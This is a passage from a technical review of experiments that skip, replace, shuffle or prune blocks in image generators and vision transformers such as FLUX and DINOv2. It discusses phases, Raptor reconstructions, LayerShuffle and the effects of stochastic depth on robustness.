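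Those two blocks come just before a change in the design. FLUX's first 19 blocks have separate weights for text and image tokens, and the other 38 use the same weights for both. The change might make the blocks next to it harder to skip, much as changes of resolution did in the 2016 networks. But it can't fully explain why middle blocks are hard to skip, because the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 has 24 blocks and no such change, and its vital blocks were 0, 7, 8 and 9.

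### A different picture is not always a worse one

Vitality measures how much a picture changes when a block is skipped, just as agreement with the intact model measures how much a language model's predictions change. Skipping a block could produce a different picture that is just as good. In *Calibri*, Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the test on FLUX with ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people will like a picture. Skipping certain blocks raised the ImageReward score.

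They then multiplied each block's update by factors from 0 to 1.5, where 0 is a skip and 1 is the original model. For every block, some factor other than 1 gave a higher score. Choosing the best of several factors on only 64 descriptions would produce some gains by chance. For a later test, which provides better evidence, the researchers adjusted the factors throughout the network together and asked 200 people to compare pictures. People preferred the adjusted FLUX in 52% of comparisons and the original in 41%. So even a fully trained generator does not give each block's update the best size, and a skip can sometimes remove a slightly harmful update.

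The early blocks are still fragile by measures of quality. In *HierarchicalPrune*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2025) removed single blocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and found the damage was usually worse near the start. They also removed three separate blocks at a time and inspected a few images. Removals up to about block 10 changed the overall structure, while removals after block 30 left it mostly intact but affected style and fine details. How fragile a generator's last blocks look therefore depends on how sensitive the score is to style and fine details.

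In *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers*, Zavadski, Heid and colleagues (2026) compared whole sets of pictures instead of matching pairs, so a change of pose alone would not count as damage. Skipping early blocks of FLUX still caused complete failure. The damage per skipped block averaged 1.18 on their scale, with a standard deviation of 3.36. This wide spread means that skipping a few blocks caused most of the damage.

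### Removing several blocks from a generator

FLUX tolerated skipping a single block, but not removing many. Zavadski and colleagues removed its least important blocks without retraining and scored the resulting images on GenEval, which checks whether images contain what the prompt describes. They compared this with shrinking the matrices inside blocks, which keeps an approximation of each block's update.

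| Parameters kept | Whole blocks removed | Matrices shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| 90% | 0.646 | 0.638 |
| 80% | 0.381 | 0.617 |
| 70% | 0.000 | 0.580 |

Removing a few blocks did almost no harm and worked better than shrinking the matrices, but the model failed completely when enough blocks were removed to cut 30% of its parameters. At that point, approximating a block's update worked far better than leaving it out. The same was true when *TOAST* replaced block 6 of DINOv2-B with a matrix instead of skipping it.

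Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pluggable Pruning with Contiguous Layer Distillation for Diffusion Transformers*, removed one, two or three of the 60 blocks in Qwen-Image, another image generator. The model lost little accuracy in drawing long passages of text. Removing adjacent blocks did less harm than removing scattered ones, which they attribute to adjacent blocks having related functions.

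Clusters of fragile blocks could produce the same result. If just the first three of 60 blocks are fragile, three blocks chosen at random include a fragile one 14% of the time, but a random run of three neighbours includes one only 5% of the time. The advantage of removing neighbours may therefore come partly from hitting fragile blocks less often.

### Exceptions to a tolerant middle

Skipping one block and skipping a run of blocks test different claims about the middle of a network. Skipping almost any single middle block in FLUX changes the picture little, but blocks 17 and 18 are important exceptions that an average over the middle can hide. DINOv2-B's block 8 was a similar exception among classifiers. In the reconstruction models, skipping a run of blocks across the middle of the aggregator does more harm than skipping an equally long run near its start, though the model might still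 work if some of those middle blocks were skipped one at a time.

A reasonable first guess is therefore that a generator will tolerate skipping any one of its middle blocks, but this is not a safe rule for choosing which blocks to remove. The guess is less reliable for a network that joins a pretrained encoder to a second stack of blocks. In such a network, the expendable blocks may be the first ones after the encoder, and the middle of the second stack can be sensitive to skipping.

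## Exchanging layers within and between phases of DINOv2

Jacobs and colleagues tested whether blocks in DINOv2-B can do each other's jobs, which skipping blocks doesn't show. They divided its 12 blocks into phases, which are runs of consecutive blocks with similar outputs, and replaced individual blocks with copies of others. ImageNet accuracy held up when the copy came from the same phase and collapsed when it came from a different one. They conclude that blocks within a phase do much the same computation. This may well be true, but part of the result has simpler explanations.

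### Finding the phases

The researchers recorded every token's vector after each block. For each pair of blocks i and j, they computed the cosine similarity between a token's vectors after the two blocks, then averaged it over tokens and images to get a table of similarities S_ij. In all the vision transformers they examined, the table has squares of high values along its diagonal, and similarity drops at the boundaries between squares.

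They locate the edges of these squares with a method they call max-cut. For a chosen number of phases, it finds the cut points that maximise

Σ over phases (average of S_ij over all pairs i, j in the phase).

Suppose a network has four blocks. Each block has a similarity of 1 with itself. Blocks 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do blocks 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.5. Cutting after block 2 gives two phases that average 0.95 each, for a total of 1.90. Cutting after block 1 gives averages of 1 for the first block and 0.76 for the other three, for a total of 1.76. The method therefore cuts after block 2.

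On DINOv2-B, using 10,000 ImageNet images and counting blocks from one, it gave these divisions:

| Phases requested | Blocks in each phase |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1–7, 8–12 |
| 3 | 1–7, 8–10, 11–12 |
| 4 | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 |

The method always returns as many phases as the user requests, so its output alone is not evidence that a network has phases. However, if similarity fell steadily with the number of blocks between two outputs, the best-scoring cut would separate the shortest permitted run of blocks at one end. The two-phase cut in DINOv2-B comes after block 7, so the vectors must change direction unevenly. The earlier cuts also stay in place when the user requests more phases, which the method does not guarantee.

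Like other averages over all tokens, these phases mostly describe the patches and hardly reflect the class token's sharp late turn.

### Copying a block into another position

Jacobs and colleagues call the operation swapping, but they describe a one-way replacement, so the replaced block no longer runs. They replaced one, two or three blocks at a time. They show the accuracies in a bar chart without printed values, and they do not say which of the phase divisions they used.

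A one-way replacement tests for similar function more directly than the 2016 exchanges, which kept both blocks' updates. If x is the vector that reaches block b, replacing b with block a changes the update by a(x) − b(x), while skipping b changes it by −b(x). When a(x) and b(x) are equally long, replacing b disturbs the vector less than skipping it only if the angle between them is below 60 degrees. Unrelated directions in 768-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so replacing b with an unrelated block would disturb the vector about 1.4 times as much as skipping b.

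The researchers report no skips for comparison, so the same-phase copies might have done little harm simply because the network did not need the blocks they replaced. In *TOAST*, however, skipping the seventh block of DINOv2-B lowered ImageNet accuracy by 45.7 points, even with a new classifier, which suggests that the network does need at least some blocks. If a copy of an earlier block could replace the seventh with little loss, the two blocks would have to make similar updates. But the bar chart combines different replacements, so it does not show the effect of replacing that block.

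The comparison of copies within and between phases also has a problem, because blocks in different phases are usually further apart. If the researchers used three phases and chose all possible single replacements equally often, a copy from the same phase would come from 2.4 positions away on average, and a copy from another phase from 5.5. Copies from the same phase would also replace one of the last two blocks only 4% of the time, compared with 24% for copies from another phase. A better comparison would copy block 7 into positions 6 and 8, which are equally close to it but in different phases.

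Differences in scale could also contribute to the collapse. Each block normalises its input, so the length of its update does not adjust to the length of the residual stream, which grows with depth in DINOv2. A late block placed earlier may therefore add an update that is too large relative to the stream. An early block placed later may add one too small to have much effect, which would make the replacement resemble a skip. Rescaling the copied block's output would show how much of the damage comes from this mismatch.

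### Rebuilding the network from a few blocks

Jacobs and colleagues suspected that a phase is close to one computation repeated several times. Their block-recurrent hypothesis holds that a few distinct blocks, each run several times in a row, can reproduce the output of a trained vision transformer at every depth ℓ:

f_ℓ(x) ≈ B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B_1^(n_1)(x).

Here f_ℓ(x) is the original network's output after ℓ blocks, B_j^(n_j) means n_j repetitions of the shared block B_j, and the repetitions add up to ℓ. The average error must stay below a tolerance ε, but the definition doesn't specify a value for ε, so whether a network satisfies the hypothesis is a matter of degree.

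To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained such a copy, called Raptor. The two-block version runs one shared block seven times and the other five times, so it takes as many steps as DINOv2-B. The researchers first trained each block separately on its own phase. At first the block received both DINOv2's correct vectors and its own previous outputs, and later only its own outputs. They then joined the blocks and trained them together to match DINOv2's vectors at all 12 depths.

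They fitted new linear heads for three tasks. Depth error measures mistakes in estimating how far away things are.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2-S | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2-B | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

This is stronger evidence of a shared computation than similar outputs, which skip connections alone can produce. A shared block that reproduces seven successive outputs has to make all seven changes with one set of weights. Matching the intermediate vectors also prevents it from making most of the change in one step and little in the others.

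On segmentation and depth, even the four-block Raptor did worse than DINOv2-S, whose vectors are half as long. Some of the gap may come from imperfect training. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Jacobs and colleagues reported only 79.9% on ImageNet for two blocks, so these scores are a lower bound on what the shared blocks can do.

### What weakens the evidence from Raptor

Because Raptor learns new weights, its success shows that one block could perform the function of a phase, but not that the seven blocks in DINOv2-B's first phase are near-copies of one another. The replacement test examines this more directly because it uses DINOv2's own blocks.

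Training the shared blocks to imitate each step separately was not enough, because errors built up when the steps ran in sequence. The three-block Raptor scored 3.9% on ImageNet when its blocks were trained only on DINOv2's correct vectors. Training them on their own outputs raised this to 72.7%.

Each shared block also receives the number of the layer it is imitating. A small network turns this number into vectors that rescale parts of the block's computation, so the block computes a slightly different function each time it is repeated, although the hypothesis requires the same function. Adding the layer number raised the accuracy of an intermediate version from 72.7% to 75.2%.

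Later work suggests that a copy can do fairly well without information about depth. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, trained a single block to imitate DINOv2-B by running 12 times. The block reached 79.4% on ImageNet and matched the two-block Raptor on segmentation, with a score of 39.7. It had to reproduce only DINOv2's final vectors, so the result is not evidence that one block could also reproduce the vectors at intermediate layers. But if one block can do almost as well as two, Raptor's result with two blocks is weak evidence that the network has exactly two phases.

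The choice of boundaries makes some difference. Jacobs and colleagues trained Raptors to copy a ViT-B fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, using either the max-cut phases or random divisions. The max-cut versions often scored more than one standard deviation above the random average. This advantage is modest, because about one random division in six would do as well if the scores were normally distributed.

Raptor reproduced the vectors of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. An untrained network has random weights and has learned no procedure to repeat, so a good fit cannot by itself show that training produced a repeated computation. Removing the skip connections from the untrained network made the fit only slightly worse, so they cannot fully explain the good fit.

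Training still affects how easy a network is to copy. When the researchers let a ViT overfit CIFAR-100, Raptor reconstructed the class token less accurately once overfitting began. Stochastic depth made the network's blocks more similar and easier to copy. The researchers reasonably conclude that the phases come partly from the architecture and partly from training.

### Small steps without repetition

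Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* that recurrence is too specific an explanation. A sequence of small residual updates would produce the same squares of high similarity even if every block did something different.

To see how, start with a vector of length 1 and let each of three blocks add an update of length 0.2, at right angles to everything before it. The updates have nothing in common, yet the cosine between the first and last vectors is still

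1/√(1 + 3 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

If the next block adds an update of length 1, again at right angles to its input, the cosine between its input and output is only 0.73. A single large update is enough to create a boundary between phases, even without repetition on either side.

This could also explain why same-phase replacements did little harm, since losing one small update and doubling another would change the vector only slightly. However, the 45.7-point loss from skipping the seventh block is hard to reconcile with a small update at that position. Comparing the effect of skipping each block with the effect of replacing it with a same-phase copy would help to decide between the explanations. If only the replacement preserved accuracy, the blocks must share a function, but if skipping preserved it too, small updates would be enough to explain the result.

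"Small" must refer here to the change in a vector's direction, not the length of the update. Tomar and colleagues found that DINOv3's patch vectors become 63 times longer between the first and last layers. In the late layers of DINOv2 and DINOv3, the updates are longer than the vectors they are added to. If such an update mostly stretches the vector, the cosine similarity between the vector before and after the update stays high.

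Their own method replaces each phase with one block that runs once. They choose the fewest phases that keep each phase's first and last outputs within a set cosine distance of each other. For each phase, they test every original block and a block with the averaged weights, and keep whichever best turns the phase's input into its final output. They then train the chosen blocks together to match the original network's vectors at the end of each phase and its final features.

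The table compares ImageNet accuracy for versions with six distinct blocks. Raptor still runs 12 steps, while the other two shortened versions run six. WDPruning is an older pruning method that does not look for phases.

| Model | Original | Raptor | One block per phase | WDPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-B | 83.1% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| DINOv3-B | 85.2% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.1% |

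After retraining, a network can classify nearly as well without the repeated steps. The original blocks may still have been repeating a computation, since adding 0.1 three times gives the same result as adding 0.3 once. The phases here are also only two blocks long on average, so the result does not show that one block could replace DINOv2-B's first seven. With five blocks instead of six, the one-step version of DINOv2-B fell to 82.4%, while Raptor kept 83.4%.

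WDPruning did almost as well, so much of the success may come from retraining rather than from finding the right phases.

The extra steps seem to matter more for the patches. On segmentation, DINOv2-B scored 47.3, compared with 44.2 for its six-block Raptor and 42.9 for the one-step version. For DINOv3-B, the corresponding scores were 54.9, 49.1 and 47.4. Repeating a block kept slightly more of the original score than replacing the phase with a single step, but both methods lost much more on segmentation than on classification.

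### Training one block to do every step

Researchers have also trained vision transformers that contain only one block from the start. These networks do not imitate an existing one, so this is a separate question from how DINOv2 works. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary and single-block models on ImageNet with the same procedure and number of steps, without stochastic depth.

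| Size | Steps | Length of token vectors | Separate blocks | One repeated block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 384 | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| Base | 12 | 768 | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Large | 24 | 1,024 | 80.8% | 80.5% |

The single-block Large model has 14.6 million parameters instead of 304.3 million but loses only 0.3 points of accuracy, while the single-block Small model loses 10. Running the Small model's block more times during training did not close the gap, but making the vectors longer helped considerably. Longer vectors may give one block enough room to respond differently as the representation changes, but the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm this.

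The repeated block behaves differently across steps, even though it is not given the step number. In the Base model, the class token's attention located the main object best around the middle steps. Accuracy stayed low for about six steps, then rose sharply and kept rising while the attention became less focused on the object. The same weights can therefore support distinct stages, because each step receives a different input.

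Exchanging two steps of a network that repeats a single block changes nothing, since every step is the same. DINOv2-B is clearly different, because copying blocks between its phases ruins it. Its blocks have specialised, although the single-block models show that a vision transformer can pass through stages without specialised blocks.

One compromise is to share most of a block and let part of it vary with depth. Bulat and colleagues share the attention weights across all steps but mix several sets of MLP weights in proportions that depend on the step. On ImageNet, using four sets instead of one raised a small model's accuracy from 70.6% to 78.2%. A Base model with four sets reached 83.0%, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary network trained the same way. Some variation with depth evidently helps narrow networks a great deal, but it does not require a completely new block at every step.

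### Phases and the tolerant middle of language models

A phase groups blocks by the similarity of their outputs, whereas a tolerant middle is defined by how little damage interference does. The two also divide the network differently, since DINOv2-B's longest phase starts at the first block, which is the most consistently fragile part of a language model. Sharing a phase does not mean that the first block is interchangeable with the next six, because the similarity table compares the outputs of blocks 1 to 12 and so leaves out how the first block changes its input.

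DINOv2-B's phase boundaries come after blocks 7 and 10, partly in the region where a language model usually tolerates interference. They also do not closely match where changing a single block does the most damage. The ninth block was the hardest to replace with a matrix in *TOAST*, but it is in the middle of a phase.

DINOv2-B kept its accuracy when up to three blocks were replaced with others from the same phase, whereas Llama2-7B failed when Sun and colleagues replaced its middle blocks with copies of the centre one. DINOv2-B's blocks may be more alike than Llama2-7B's, but the results are only loosely comparable because the tests used different tasks and the copies were chosen differently.

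Swapping neighbouring blocks, as Lad and colleagues did in language models, would allow a closer comparison. If DINOv2-B's phases mark real changes in function, swapping blocks 7 and 8 should do more damage than swapping blocks 6 and 7. If the damage is about the same, distance or scale probably caused much of the collapse seen when layers were exchanged between phases.

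## Training vision transformers on missing and shuffled layers

A block may fail in a new position only because it never ran there during training. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) tested how far training can change this. They wanted networks that could run across many loosely connected devices, where one device might fail or respond out of turn. Ordinary vision transformers failed completely when all their blocks ran in random order, but fine-tuning them on random orders restored most of the accuracy.

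Training with missing blocks is much more common, and it makes networks more tolerant of skips. It only partly explains why some vision transformers tolerate skips better than others, because at least one ViT-B tolerates them well without this training.

### Running all 12 blocks in random order

Freiberger and colleagues started from published versions of ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B. They used the DeiT-B variant that also learns to imitate a convolutional network through an extra token. They trained the ordinary models for one more epoch with the 12 blocks in their original order. They trained the others for up to 20 epochs, with a new random block order for every batch of images.

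They also tried two variants of shuffled training. In one, each block receives its current position as a learned vector of 32 numbers, which a small added network mixes into every token. In the other, each block has a small classifier that predicts the block's current position from its output. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, averaged over five networks of each kind.

| Model | Order when tested | Ordinary training | Shuffled training | Shuffled, position given | Shuffled, position predicted |
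|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Original | 82.6% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random | 0.1% | 62.8% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| DeiT-B | Original | 81.2% | 76.6% | 76.2% | 75.1% |
| DeiT-B | Random | 0.1% | 66.6% | 65.9% | 64.5% |

With their layers in random order, the ordinary models did no better than guessing. Training with shuffled layers recovered most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy in the original order by 5 to 7 points. The retrained networks were still 10 to 12 points more accurate in the original order than in random order, probably because they had first learned to classify in the original order.

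Shuffled training reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer training images. When the layers ran in their original order, ViT-B's accuracy was 64.4% after shuffled training, down from 89.6%, and DeiT-B's was 75.0%, down from 87.3%. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that ViT-B needs more training data than DeiT-B.

### Why the collapse is weak evidence about the middle

A random order of 12 blocks leaves the first block in place one time in 12, and both the first and last in place one time in 132. If a vision transformer failed whenever its first or last block moved, it would fail on nearly every full shuffle, even if it tolerated any reordering of the blocks in between.

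The earlier reordering tests were much gentler. Veit and colleagues kept every block within its stage, and Sun and colleagues' mildest shuffle rearranged only the middle five of Llama2-7B's 32 blocks. In ViT-B, changing about the same share would mean swapping the sixth and seventh blocks.

The average accuracy could still provide some evidence about the middle blocks if it covered enough orders. Suppose every order that moves an end block gives 0.1% accuracy. For ViT-B to average 0.13%, the orders that keep both end blocks in place would have to average only about 4%, which would be evidence that shuffling all ten middle blocks also ruins the network.

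However, it is unclear how many orders were averaged. Freiberger and colleagues describe drawing a new order for every forward pass, but they mention only five random orders when discussing networks with fewer blocks. If there were five, there is a 96% chance that none kept both the first and last blocks in place.

A search of the preprint literature found no study that shuffles only the middle blocks of a trained vision transformer. In the closest test, Jacobs and colleagues replaced blocks of DINOv2-B with copies of other blocks from the same phase, rather than changing the blocks' order.

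### What blocks learn from shuffled training

After shuffled training, a block can apparently adjust to its position without receiving that position as input. Providing the position raised ViT-B's accuracy with blocks in random order by 0.8 points and lowered DeiT-B's by 0.7. In the variant with position classifiers, the predicted positions were correct 99.99% of the time.

Freiberger and colleagues conclude that a block's input contains enough information to identify its position. The classifiers' success is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the training rewarded the whole network for making positions easy to identify. Each block could have learned to add a signal to the stream that later blocks could count. The networks without a position classifier were not rewarded for this, so they may carry less information about position.

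The researchers also measured how much each block of a ViT-B added to the class token as its position changed. With ordinary training, the length of this update depended little on position. After shuffled training, blocks often made longer updates near their original positions and shorter ones elsewhere. The researchers infer that a block learns to reduce its output when its input is unfamiliar, so that the skip connection passes that input on almost unchanged.

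If that is right, shuffling the blocks is partly equivalent to skipping some of them, because a block that adds almost nothing has nearly the same effect as one that doesn't run. But many of the displaced blocks must still contribute to accuracy. A random order moves a block by about four positions on average and leaves only about three of the 12 blocks within one position of where they started. With just three blocks running in their original order, the retrained ViT-B reached about 18% accuracy, compared with 63% with all 12 in random order.

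The outputs of a retrained block also varied with its position. When the researchers projected these outputs onto a two-dimensional map, those from positions near the network's input formed a separate group. The researchers suggest that extracting simple visual features requires special treatment. Some of the separation may come from the skip connection, since a block's output includes its input, and few blocks have changed that input near the start of the network.

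### Training with missing blocks

LayerDrop, the transformer version of stochastic depth, skips some blocks during training but keeps the rest in order. In *ADMN*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on a 12-block ViT-Base. They pretrained the network to reconstruct hidden parts of ImageNet images, then fine-tuned it to classify the images. Each stage could use either normal training or LayerDrop, which bypassed each block 20% of the time. They then removed blocks from the finished networks and measured ImageNet accuracy without further training.

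| Blocks removed | No LayerDrop | In pretraining only | In fine-tuning only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 77.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 71.5% | 76.9% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 65.1% | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| 6 | 33.9% | 38.8% | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| 7 | 13.7% | 23.6% | 66.7% | 66.9% |

Fine-tuning with LayerDrop lowered the intact network's accuracy by about one point and gave no advantage when one block was removed. It helped when two or more blocks were removed, and with seven removed, accuracy was 53 points higher than without LayerDrop. The result for one block is consistent with the small benefit that Veit and colleagues found for single skips.

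The ordinary network was also fairly robust, losing 1.2 points without one block and 11 without four. Wu and colleagues removed roughly every other block, starting from the middle, and the first and last blocks stayed in place for up to six removals. These results therefore show only how well the network tolerates gaps in its middle.

Using LayerDrop only in pretraining made much less difference, probably because ordinary fine-tuning then readjusted the weights to a complete set of blocks. This explanation fits another test, in which the researchers trained networks to locate a small remote-controlled car and froze most of the blocks during fine-tuning. There, LayerDrop in pretraining helped, although LayerDrop in fine-tuning still had the larger effect.

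Training a vision transformer to tolerate missing blocks does not make it tolerate reordered ones. Freiberger and colleagues also fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 with 20% LayerDrop, and it failed when its blocks ran in random order, whether it used three, six, nine or all 12. When both networks ran six blocks in the original order, the one trained with shuffled blocks did about as well as the LayerDrop network, even though it had not been trained with missing blocks. With nine blocks, it did slightly worse.

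With LayerDrop, a block may train on a stream that lacks some earlier blocks' updates, but never on one that contains updates from later blocks. In shuffled training, the stream may both lack earlier updates and contain later ones. For example, when the tenth block runs third, the stream has received only two updates, much as if most of the earlier blocks were missing.

### Higher rates of stochastic depth

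Jacobs and colleagues tested whether stochastic depth produces phases by training ViT-B networks from scratch on CIFAR-100. Every block in a network had the same probability of being dropped, and this rate ranged from 0 to 0.9 across networks. The researchers excluded the networks with rates of 0.7 and above from most of the analysis because training went wrong. Among the rest, a higher rate made the outputs of different blocks more similar, improved accuracy, and made the network easier to copy with a three-block Raptor.

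The greater similarity may arise because, when a block is often missing during training, the next block must work with either x or x + f(x) as its input. Training can make this easier by keeping the update f(x) small or by making the two inputs similar in the ways that matter to the next block. Either change should also reduce the damage from skipping a block.

But Jacobs and colleagues did not skip or exchange blocks in these networks, so the experiment does not measure tolerance directly. Stochastic depth could also have made the networks easier for Raptor to copy by reducing overfitting, since it improved accuracy on this small dataset and Raptor copies overfitted networks less well. The measure of copying was also lenient, because it allowed Raptor's vectors to be rescaled and shifted before they were compared with the original network's. Skipping one block at a time in each network would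 be a simple way to measure how much tolerance each rate of stochastic depth adds.

### Which published models used it

In the earlier lesion tests, the original ViTs had been trained without stochastic depth, the DeiT-B models with a little, and DINOv2-Giant with a lot. The table compares their ImageNet accuracy, using the original classifier throughout, and adds two of the networks trained by Wu and colleagues.

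| Model | Stochastic depth rate | Blocks removed | Intact accuracy | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0 | 4 of 12 | 80.3% | 3.3% |
| DeiT-B | 0.1 | 4 of 12 | 81.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-B of Wu and colleagues, no LayerDrop | 0 | 4 of 12 | 81.2% | 70.0% |
| ViT-B of Wu and colleagues, LayerDrop in fine-tuning | 0.2 | 4 of 12 | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.4 | 12 of 40 | 86.5% | 81.1% |

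Stochastic depth is evidently not necessary for DeiT-B's level of tolerance. With six blocks removed, a network of the same size trained without stochastic depth (third row) scored 33.9%, compared with 38.5% for DeiT-B. The comparison is rough because the choice of blocks differed, but it considerably weakens the case from the first two rows that stochastic depth explains DeiT-B's tolerance.

DeiT-B was also rarely trained with several blocks missing at once. Touvron and colleagues note that DeiT's drop rate, which rises through the network to 0.1, averages 0.05. If training drops whole blocks independently at a constant rate of 0.05, four or more of the 12 are missing only about 0.2% of the time. With LayerDrop at 20%, this happens about 21% of the time.

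Other parts of the training differed too. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), which introduced DeiT, lists several techniques that the original ViT-B lacked, including random changes to colour and shape, blending two pictures, pasting part of one picture into another, and erasing patches. Training DeiT-B without stochastic depth could isolate its effect, but when the researchers tried this, the network reached only 3.4% accuracy. They suggest that the other settings may not have suited the change.

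Weight decay, learning rate and dropout are unlikely to explain the difference in robustness between ViT-B and DeiT-B. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViT-B on ImageNet-21k with a weight decay of 0.03, close to DeiT-B's 0.05, and the same peak learning rate of 0.001. They also used 10% dropout, while DeiT-B had none, so ViT-B should have been the more robust of the two if dropout were the main source of tolerance.

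The training images may matter more. DeiT-B and the networks of Wu and colleagues were trained only on ImageNet, whereas the ViT-B that collapsed was also trained on ImageNet-21k, as was the ViT-B that failed in Chen and colleagues' random removals. The 2021 tests fit the same pattern. This evidence is tentative because it comes from a handful of models with different training procedures.

### DINOv2 and the effect of distillation

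Stochastic depth is a stronger candidate for explaining the tolerance of DINOv2-Giant. According to *DINOv2* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, training used a rate of 40%, so each image missed updates equivalent to about 16 of the model's 40 blocks on average. When Viespoli and Nanni removed ten blocks, the network therefore had more of its blocks than it usually had in training. Even with 16 removed, it lost only one point on average with new classifiers. The match is not exact, because they removed the same blocks for every image, while training removed different ones each time.

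DINOv2 was trained with stochastic depth for other reasons. The technique saved computation and, together with another change, made training more stable, although the two changes lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by 1.2 points in a test on a Large model.

Unlike the Giant, the Small, Base and Large versions of DINOv2 were trained to imitate a larger model, the Giant itself, with stochastic depth turned off. This complicates the suggestion that distillation leaves a model with little spare capacity. DINOv2-B may be fragile because it is a compressed copy, because it was not trained with missing blocks, or because it has fewer blocks than the Giant. Distilling the same Base model with stochastic depth on would separate the first two explanations.

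Stochastic depth can also distort comparisons between model sizes. *DeiT III* (2022) sets the rate for training on ImageNet at 0 for the Small model, 0.1 for Base, 0.4 for Large and 0.5 for Huge. If the larger models in that family tolerate more missing blocks, some of the advantage could come from having more blocks dropped during training. The original ViTs allow a cleaner comparison because none of them used stochastic depth, and the Large model still tolerated skipped blocks much better than the Base model.
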